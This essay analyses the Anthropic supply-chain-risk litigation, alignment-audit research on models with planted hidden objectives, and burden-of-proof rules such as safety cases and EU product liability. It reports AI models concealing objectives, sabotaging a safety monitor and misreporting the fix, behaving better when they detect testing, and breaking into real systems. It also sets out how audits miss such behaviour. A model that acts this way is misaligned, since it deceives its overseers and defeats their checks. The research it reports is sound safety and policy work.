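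The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. No record showed any official calling the company untrustworthy before the dispute became public. The government had told the court that it worried about secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had signed.

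That last step is questionable, because Hegseth's ultimatum had made the designation conditional on Anthropic's refusal, which suggests that signing would have prevented it. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit later took the opposite view, attributing the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech. Anthropic refused and publicly explained its refusal at almost the same time, so the two possible motives are hard to separate. Under the order of proof that Lin applied, the government loses if it cannot separate them.

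### The duty to consider something milder

The last step in disparate impact analysis is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, and section 3252 has a similar step. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also send committees of Congress a discussion of the measures he considered and why he rejected them.

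The main difference is that Title VII requires the worker to show that a better practice exists, while section 3252 requires the government to rule out milder measures before it acts, much as employers had to under *Lorillard*. An official can meet this duty by listing the options, examining them and recording what was wrong with each.

Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but the six identical letters he sent to notify the committees discussed none. Lin held that repeating the statute's words did not amount to the reasoned determination the statute requires. She also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. The Pentagon's rules give that task to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had done it while negotiating with the company he was assessing. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because a proper discussion might have changed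 the decision.

The Pentagon had the obvious alternative of using its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The government's lawyers answered that this would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Michael's memorandum had not raised that problem, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. To address the fear of a poisoned update, the Pentagon could have taken the even milder step of keeping the version it had tested and refusing new ones until it was satisfied with them.

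### The D.C. Circuit's answer: what a supplier does, not why

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed the kind of risk the 2018 Act covers.

Anthropic had argued that the Act was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, quotes the majority's reply, which defines "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, neither verb requires a bad motive or concealment, and the Act concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

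The Act's wording gives this reading some support, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb in the list. But the last item is "otherwise manipulate", and "otherwise" suggests conduct similar to the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

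Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read the Act, with its legislative history, as a response to "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor that can and will enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her objection is serious because that definition would cover a published limit on what a model will do, which the buyer can read before signing, as well as a secret loyalty to a foreign government that the buyer cannot discover.

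The American rule on defeat devices also disregards purpose, but the EPA applies its presumption only after measuring a car's emissions. The Pentagon had no comparable measurement of Claude. If motive is irrelevant, evidence of good motives is too, so years of reliable service could not help Anthropic much.

Deference also mattered more in the Washington ruling than in the California one. According to CCIA, the majority said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". The same three judges had declined in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

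Both courts accepted that officials are better than judges at predicting threats. They differed over whether a supplier's hostility is part of that prediction or part of the legal definition. A court can defer to officials on how likely sabotage is, but it has less reason to defer on whether the statute requires hostility, since interpreting statutes is the court's job. The rulings do not flatly contradict each other here, because "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 point to hostility more clearly than "manipulate" does.

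### Choosing between models nobody can verify

The government has a strong argument as a buyer. It cannot see inside Claude, a sabotaged model could cause soldiers' deaths, and by the time it had proof of sabotage, the damage would be done. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, adds an argument about accountability. It says a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations.

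Anthropic had little more evidence to offer. It had explained why it could not access a model after deployment, and the Pentagon had done its own testing of Claude. No supplier can prove that its next model will have no hidden objective, so a rule requiring such proof would exclude every supplier or, more likely, only the one the government was in a dispute with.

The error-cost formula needs a small change for a buyer who has to choose among several models that nobody can verify. Let p_A be the probability that Anthropic's model contains a hidden function, p_B the same probability for a rival's model, C_m the cost of using a sabotaged model, and S the cost of switching. Security alone justifies switching when

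(p_A − p_B) × C_m > S.

Suppose switching from Claude to another model costs $100 million and a sabotaged model would cost $100 billion. Switching is worth the money if Claude's probability of being sabotaged is more than 0.1 percentage points higher than the other model's. If the probabilities are equal, switching gains nothing, whether they are 2% or 20%. Once the government conceded that the technology was equally risky, its case depended on evidence about the supplier.

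That evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's objections to some military uses give it a possible motive to obstruct them. But a company that meant to build in a secret restriction would do better to sign the contract and say nothing. A cautious buyer might still act on a faint suspicion, because it needs little evidence to reject a supplier and can find another. The same suspicion is a poor basis for a public finding that a company endangers national security.

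### Declining to buy and branding a supplier

The Pentagon did not need grounds for suspicion to stop buying Claude. It wanted a model without restrictions, and Anthropic would not sell it one. Lin repeats in her order that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, and her March injunction did not require it to keep using Claude. But as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out, the Pentagon chose a rarely used security statute over the ordinary ways of ending a contract.

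The designation kept Anthropic from supplying sensitive systems, even through other contractors. Hegseth's announcement went further and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. The government later admitted it had no statutory authority for that order. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

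Because of this damage, Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond first. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only by suing. Michael's memorandum is dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. If the Pentagon had put its concerns to Anthropic before acting, the company could have corrected the mistake about access to deployed models. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about the Chinese company Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that the government had to disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a reply before applying such a label, unless it had a particular need to act urgently.

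Customers will probably still see a designation under section 4713 as an accusation, even though the D.C. Circuit has removed motive from the definition. The majority made the label easier to apply without making it less damaging, which gives the government a reason to use it when cancelling a contract would be enough.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

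The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic has won its case under section 3252 but remains excluded under section 4713, and both results stand unless a court changes one of them.

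## What an audit can show about a model's hidden objective

Researchers can measure how often tests miss the kind of tampering the Pentagon feared. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to investigators who do not know what the behaviour is, and count how often the investigators find it. Testing on these planted-objective models is the main way to judge an *alignment audit*, a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives.

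### The first blind audit

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, set the pattern for such audits. Its test model, a version of Claude, had the objective of producing whatever automated graders score highly. The researchers made up 52 grading errors for it to exploit. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, whether or not it belonged there, and to Python code with variable names in a non-standard style.

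In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the three training stages on Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model. The model first read invented documents describing the errors, then practised exploiting them, and finally learned to resist questions about its aim. A model aiming for high marks had a reason to be secretive, because one of the invented errors was that graders gave extremely low marks to any answer admitting that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour.

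Both groups of researchers left five of the errors out of the practice stage. A model that had only learned a set of habits would not exploit those five, while a model that aimed at the graders' approval would, because it had read about them. The rebuilt model exploited them. Automated questioners then got almost no confessions from it, even when the researchers had told the questioners what its hidden objective was.

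In the original experiment, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Samuel Marks, one of the paper's lead authors, told VentureBeat about teams spending a few days on such audits. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts. The result suggests that access to the weights and data matters, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

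One way to uncover the objective was to make the model write the user's next message, since it had learned to keep the objective secret when answering as the assistant but not when writing as the user. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this revealed the objective in only 1.2% of samples, while having the model complete a third-person description of the assistant revealed it in 11.4%. Another way was to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. The original audit used one trained on the invented documents themselves, an advantage that an outside auditor would not normally have.

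After the rebuilt model was trained to keep its objective secret, both conversational tricks failed almost completely. A standard sparse autoencoder still found a feature that activated when the model exploited an error, whether by recommending films or by adding pointless decimal places to numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game, so they cannot tell whether a team would have found the objective from this clue.

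### What access adds

Auditors have *black-box access* if they see only a model's inputs and outputs. With *white-box access* they can also examine its weights, internal activity or training data. People can play a blind game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent with chat, data and interpretability tools solved the original game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were those for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data by meaning. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so the rates may overstate its ability.

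Training data probably helped more in this game than it would in many real disputes, because the planted objective came from documents that described it, and a search could find them. An accidental objective has no such documents, although the examples that caused it may still be in the data. But someone who plants a secret loyalty has to train it in somehow, so a search of the data may find it.

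The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar game, in which one team built models that deliberately did badly in tests of their abilities. The institute studied ten methods of detecting them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier games that black-box access was not enough to identify these models, though its own results are more favourable to black-box methods.

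### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others need a particular context. For example, some versions subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others uncritically praise anyone who seems to be a researcher at Anthropic.

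Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess to the behaviour. The milder method gave a model answers to imitate that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the harsher one also marked its past confessions as bad examples. These combinations produced 56 models. Before the training against confession, models taught by demonstration confessed on about 9% of test prompts and models taught by documents on about 51%. The harsher method reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

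An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it could name ten possible behaviours, and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
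| Writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes a varied batch of prompts for the tool. Without it, the last three tools did no better than chat alone. White-box tools helped with some models but never matched these three. On models taught by documents and given the milder secrecy training, white-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the harsher training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

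How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received milder secrecy training. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received harsher secrecy training, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points with that group. Nobody knows which group is more like models with real hidden objectives. A developer that reports that its audit finds most planted behaviours should therefore also report how it planted them.

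A single tool could make a large difference in a particular case. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. When a tool had these models write users' messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in their training. The agent followed up this hint, which let it find the trigger without guesswork, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for another.

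These results do not show that an outsider with a chat subscription can do as well as an auditor who has the developer's help. The three best tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat window offers none of them. AuditBench also left out searching the training data, which had helped so much in the earlier game. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

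A larger problem with using the success rates as evidence in court is that they cannot show how often the agent would accuse a model with no planted behaviour, since all 56 models have one. A run also counts as a success if only one of ten guesses is right, and in a dispute the other nine would be false accusations.

### Why a useful tool may not help

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. The agent never had the model continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could. Other tools misled the agent. Agents that read Petri's results questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering a model towards honesty made it claim faults it did not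 have, which the agent then investigated.

Recognising the right explanation was also difficult. One model had learned to become peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described exactly that, but agents wrongly concluded that the model wanted to please the user.

Anthropic tested its own procedure for auditing models before release in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which model was which had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one. The automated auditor's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three.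 The auditor had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but they got lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder faults. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

A regulator who receives only an audit's summary could miss evidence that the auditor already has. The conversations are more useful, as the score sheets would have been in Amara's case. The experiment was also fairly easy, as its title indicates, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit.

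### Getting a model to confess

Direct questions work badly on a model that has learned to deny its objective, but developers can try to train it to be honest again. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden objectives.

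The researchers then gave the model four long tasks. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors, with secret instructions to use American Airlines despite its far higher fares and to keep this confidential. Afterwards they questioned it. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The retrained version admitted it almost every time, and when it had no secret instructions, it falsely claimed to have some in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means that questioning caught every hidden objective and raised no false alarms. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and in three of the four tasks it did so just as readily when it had an innocent cover story.

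The lesson generalized only because the model had learned to make the mistakes itself. When the researchers trained it only to admit errors already written into the conversation, it revealed no details of its hidden objective. The retraining also made the model worse at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's when the two conflicted. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%.

These are the best detection figures in this field, but they come from an unusually favourable case, because the secret objective was in written instructions that the model could read. Li and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe an objective it acquired in training, in which case even an honest model could not disclose it. An airline's customer also could not use the method, because it requires permission to retrain the model.

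Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried a similar method on trained-in behaviours from AuditBench. They trained the ordinary Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, to imitate a suspect model's answers to everyday requests. The copy tended to learn the hidden behaviour faster than it learned to conceal it. When asked directly about hidden goals, the suspect models disclosed them 22% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the copies at the stage of training when they disclosed most. Removing every answer that openly displayed the behaviour made no significant difference, so the information must have passed through subtler patterns in the answers.

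But the gains were much smaller when the copy started from a different base model or when the suspect model had gone through the harsher secrecy training. Usually only the developer of a commercial model has a suitable base model.

Even a model's private reasoning may be unreliable evidence of what it believes. In September 2026, Anthropic published its analysis of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one incident, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. But it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this.

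### What an accuser could bring

A first showing has to give the developer something to answer, but it need not prove a hidden objective. The most persuasive evidence in these experiments is a record of what a model did. One of Anthropic's saboteur models was assigned to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. A harmless model might do something like that once by mistake. If a model did it repeatedly and comparable models did not, the developer would need to explain why. Green needed the same kind of comparison with white employees.

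An accuser often suspects a behaviour but cannot find the prompt that triggers it. A method from November 2026 gets round this. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly retrain the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small part of its adjustable numbers change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere learns to show it everywhere. A model without it learns much less, because the restricted training is not enough to teach it something new. Their measure is

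(score after restricted training) / (score after unrestricted training),

so a value near 1 means that a small push was enough.

They first built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, along with five clean counterparts. Ten prompting techniques could not tell the two groups apart, but restricted training could. The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted, which matters more for real disputes. Qwen3.6, a freely downloadable Chinese model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of its parameters free to change, it scored 0.64 for this behaviour. It scored 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in it.

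The accuser still has to know what to look for in order to write the examples, and has to be able to retrain the model. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

A model's confession to a hidden objective is weaker evidence than its behaviour. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed the ordinary Llama model to name its hidden goal, it sometimes made one up, usually about keeping users engaged or promoting the fictional company that had supposedly built it. Judges scored these answers as confessions to one planted behaviour in 9% of cases and to another in 6.5%, though the model had neither. Models that did have those behaviours confessed almost every time after the copying procedure, so a high and stable confession rate is some evidence of a hidden objective, but a single confession shows very little.

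The accuser's choice of test conditions can also produce the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to score how often models cheated on impossible programming tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the model's performance on a related test. Much of the increase appeared even when the auditor saw only a short summary of the test's topic. Giving the auditor a real piece of software for inspiration lowered the score in some pairings, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. The researchers found no consistent effect for the other two behaviours they studied. Still, a developer could honestly report 1.3 for a model that an accuser had honestly scored at 4.8, so each side would have to disclose its set-up before anyone could compare the numbers.

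### What a developer could answer

A developer facing a specific accusation can open its training data, let the accuser's expert use tools that ordinary users lack, and show that the suspicious conversations have an innocent cause. It is harder to show that a model has no hidden objective at all. Marks told VentureBeat that a company might one day give its model to people with a proven record of finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would provide some assurance.

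How much assurance depends on how good those people are, and a developer can test that by mixing planted-objective models in with the real one, as Anthropic did with its saboteurs. The test has to be bigger than Anthropic's, though. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs will still catch three out of three about one time in twenty:

0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

To show with the same confidence that an auditor catches at least 90% of planted models, a developer would need to test 29 of them with no misses, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The auditor also needs to be tested for false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor cleared both harmless models, but an auditor who wrongly accuses half of all harmless models would clear two out of two a quarter of the time. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor also gave each harmless model some chance, below 50%, of being a saboteur, because he had noticed things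 he would have wanted to follow up. A regulator that blocks any model with more than a 1% chance of being a saboteur might have blocked both.

Even a large test would measure only how well auditors find behaviours that somebody thought to plant. Planted objectives may be easier to find than real ones, because a short burst of training on one behaviour tends to leave a small, clear trace in a model, while an objective that develops over the whole of training may be spread more widely. They may also be harder to find, because researchers deliberately train their models to conceal them, and a model with an accidental objective may have had no such training. Kane and colleagues' results with Qwen suggest that auditors can find at least some accidental behaviours. Deliberate ones may be harder to find, since secret loyalties like those in Lamerton and Roger's work have escaped black-box audits.

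A clean result is even less informative if the model can tell that it is being audited, and newer evidence suggests that at least one model behaves better when it can. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, describes a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an audit that Fable 5.2 recognised could find only about a fifth of the cheating that happens when no test is mentioned.

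In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators read the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model chose to do in 43% of the test conversations. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers of the audit can tell that they should trust the good results less, but not how much less.

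A developer could supply the missing number by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and reporting the difference. This would be a useful answer to an accuser, but it would not establish that the model has no hidden objective, because the model might respond to signs the developer had not thought to vary.

Events outside the planned audits can also change a developer's risk assessment. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity exercises.

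## Proposals and laws that make the developer prove safety

Anthropic gave the model that rating itself, and the audits behind it could not rule out a hidden objective. A regulator who receives such a rating must still decide what to do if the evidence is inconclusive. Some writers and legislators think the model should in that case stay off the market until its developer can show it is safe.

### The argument for a developer's burden

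*Shifting the burden of proof*, a 2023 blog post, was an early argument that a developer should have to produce evidence that its model is safe, and that a government or government-approved body should review that evidence. The post was a reply to people who thought a company should be free to release a model as long as an outside evaluation team had found nothing wrong with it.

The post's first premise is that the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity would be a far greater loss than getting safe AI a few years or decades later. In the error-cost formula, this makes C_m so much larger than C_w that even a small probability of a hidden objective justifies holding a model back. The premise is persuasive for a model that could help to cause a catastrophe, but much less so for a chatbot that favours its maker's headphones. A regulator who applied the same threshold to both would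 block many models with no hidden objective in order to prevent some bad purchases.

The post also argues that tests may miss harmful properties because these may emerge suddenly, a model may have an incentive to hide them, and the science of testing may not improve quickly enough. It accepts that progress might be gradual and failures easy to notice, but describes relying on this as extremely risky. Later audit experiments support part of this worry, since black-box tests have missed loyalties with narrow triggers.

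Who bears the burden also affects how good the tests become. Suppose two models in every hundred have a hidden objective, and developers may release a model unless an evaluator finds one. An evaluator who catches half of the bad models lets one through, and an evaluator who catches none lets both through. Developers have no commercial reason to prefer the better evaluator. But if they have to bring the probability of a hidden objective below some threshold before release, they have a reason to pay for a test that works.

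That incentive can backfire if the regulator accepts only behavioural tests. To check a finished model for deception, an evaluator has to outwit a system that may be trying to avoid detection. It may be easier to train a model so that it never becomes deceptive, but the developer would get no credit for doing so under such a rule. People could also come to treat passing the tests as equivalent to being safe. The regulator should therefore accept evidence about training as well.

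The post's remaining premise is that developers have more money, expertise and access to their models than independent auditors do. It compares developers to drug companies, which have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a medicine. The premise is Hay and Spier's argument about the cost of evidence, and it is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence they have. It does not determine who should lose when both sides have seen all the evidence and still do not know whether the system has a hidden objective. To settle that, the post has to rely on the stakes and on the weakness of the tests.

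People often add that developers profit from releasing a model, though the post does not use this argument. Profit is a reason to make developers pay for the tests and to have someone else check the results, but being willing to pay does not help a developer if no adequate test exists.

### Would the rule be a ban?

Taken literally, a duty to prove that a model is safe would ban new models, because nobody knows how to prove it. The post suggests that a developer might meet the standard with tools that let people understand all or nearly all of a model's decision-making. No developer has such tools, and the post favors caution until they do. People who support a ban should argue for it openly rather than introduce it through a rule of evidence.

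A government that wanted to avoid a ban could weaken the requirement until it had little to do with safety. Officials might accept a file of several thousand pages, which only large companies could produce. They might also ask for proof of something narrow and easy to check, such as the model never printing a racial slur. A developer could meet either requirement even if its model had a secret loyalty.

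Asking for "evidence" instead of "proof" is more realistic. A developer would then report how much effort it put into attacking its own model and what it found. But a requirement for evidence doesn't specify how convincing the evidence has to be. Audi gave California's regulators a presentation as evidence, and they approved its cars the next day. A duty to produce evidence needs a standard of proof, or at least a reviewer who can check the evidence.

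Careful firms may also fall behind careless ones. Suppose a regulator blocks a careful firm's model and some of its users switch to a rival that the regulator cannot reach. Let p_c be the probability that the careful firm's model has a hidden objective, p_r the same probability for the rival's model, and s the share of users who switch. If harm grows in proportion to use, blocking reduces the expected harm only when

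s × p_r < p_c.

If the probability is 1% for the careful firm and 5% for the rival, blocking the careful firm's system increases the overall risk once more than a fifth of its users switch to the rival. This is a serious objection to a burden that one company takes on voluntarily. It is weaker against a law that binds every seller in a country, although foreign models that anyone can download would remain a problem.

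### What a developer's showing looks like

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a set of test results, a safety case has to explain why the results support the conclusion. It is more achievable than proof that a system is safe in general because it covers only the stated use.

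In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk that was close to a safety case, as practice for the cases it expected to have to make about more capable models. Focusing mainly on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assessed whether the model might act on goals of its own inside an organisation, for example by tampering with code or research, in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

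Anthropic argued in the report that Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals and would have trouble pursuing them if it did, so its case did not depend on proving that the model had no hidden objective. For the first claim, Anthropic cited its alignment assessment and its experience with the model and its predecessors. For the second, it cited some monitoring and security, and the model's limited ability to work through a complicated plan without writing its reasoning down, where people could read it. Anthropic then went through specific ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and explained why each was unlikely.

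Arguing in layers like this can support a stronger conclusion than any one layer could. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous objective, a 10% chance of being able to act on it if it has one, and a 20% chance of avoiding detection if it acts. The chance of undetected sabotage is then

5% × 10% × 20% = 0.1%.

The numbers are invented, and the second and third are easy to underestimate. A model that has hidden an objective from its auditors is probably better than average at planning and at avoiding monitors. If those two chances are really 50% and 60% for such a model, the result is 1.5%, fifteen times as high. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether one layer's failure would make the others more likely to fail.

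Anthropic had two groups review the report, an internal team and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Both agreed with its overall assessment of the risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence behind it. A regulator can rely more on a conclusion that critics accept for their own reasons. But the pilot was limited because Anthropic chose the question and the reviewers, and no one who disagreed could have stopped it from selling the model.

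Later evidence has weakened some of these layers for newer models. Visible reasoning is less reassuring after the cybersecurity incident in which a Claude model's reasoning did not match its actions, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model often recognises that it is being tested. A developer therefore has to redo its safety case for each new model.

This kind of case also works better for some hidden objectives than for others. Sabotaging a research programme takes planning, so a developer can argue that its model is not capable enough or that monitors would catch the sabotage. A chatbot needs no special ability to recommend one company's painkiller over another's, and each recommendation looks harmless to a monitor. To rule out a commercial or political loyalty, the developer would have to rely mostly on the first layer, which is the hardest to establish.

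### European liability law

Developers make a safety case before release, while liability law applies after someone has been hurt and leaves a court to decide who must prove what. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. One became the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the other, the AI Liability Directive.

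The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without showing that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive provides several ways to help with this.

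Suppose Lotte, who lives in Germany, asks a health chatbot about her back pain. It recommends one company's painkiller without asking about her kidneys, and she ends up in hospital. She finds other users whose saved conversations show the chatbot giving the same advice to people it should have warned, and she suspects it secretly favours the company.

Lotte first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the chatbot's maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. Lotte might get the maker's test results and any training documents that concern the painkiller, but probably not everything the model learned from.

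If the maker fails to disclose what the court has ordered, the court must presume that the chatbot is defective. This is stronger than the rule in *Meister*, which allowed but did not require a court to count an employer's silence against the employer. It also addresses the worry about xAI's one-sentence explanation for Grok's behaviour, since a developer ordered to disclose its records cannot safely rely on its word alone.

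The maker may instead disclose everything without helping Lotte, because nobody can read a hidden objective from a model's weights. If she still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the directive also requires the court to presume either one once she shows that it is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it.

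How much the presumption helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact before accepting it as proved, so having to show only that it is likely makes a claimant's task much easier. In Ireland the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not", so the presumption may add little. In both countries, Lotte still loses unless she shows that a defect is likely. If she does and doubt remains, the maker loses.

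She does not have to prove that the model has a secret loyalty. Advice that puts people with kidney disease in hospital is unsafe whether it comes from a planted objective, an accident of training or an ordinary error. Like the American rule on defeat devices, the directive applies to effects, so the court does not have to decide what the model's objective was.

The maker has a defence that could matter a good deal for hidden objectives. The maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Lotte can therefore cite the weakness of current audits to show that proof is excessively difficult, while the maker can cite it to argue that nobody could have found the problem.

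The standard is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew. A maker that never searched its training data could not plead ignorance if a search would have revealed the loyalty. As researchers publish better methods, such as Kane and colleagues' restricted retraining, the defence should become harder to use. In Lotte's case it would probably fail anyway, because a tester who asked about painkillers and kidney disease could have found the dangerous advice without knowing its cause.

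The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but only for individuals, and it excludes property and data that people use solely for work. It does not help a traveller who loses only money when his booking assistant steers him to an expensive airline. This is a large gap, because many secret loyalties would work by influencing what people buy or believe.

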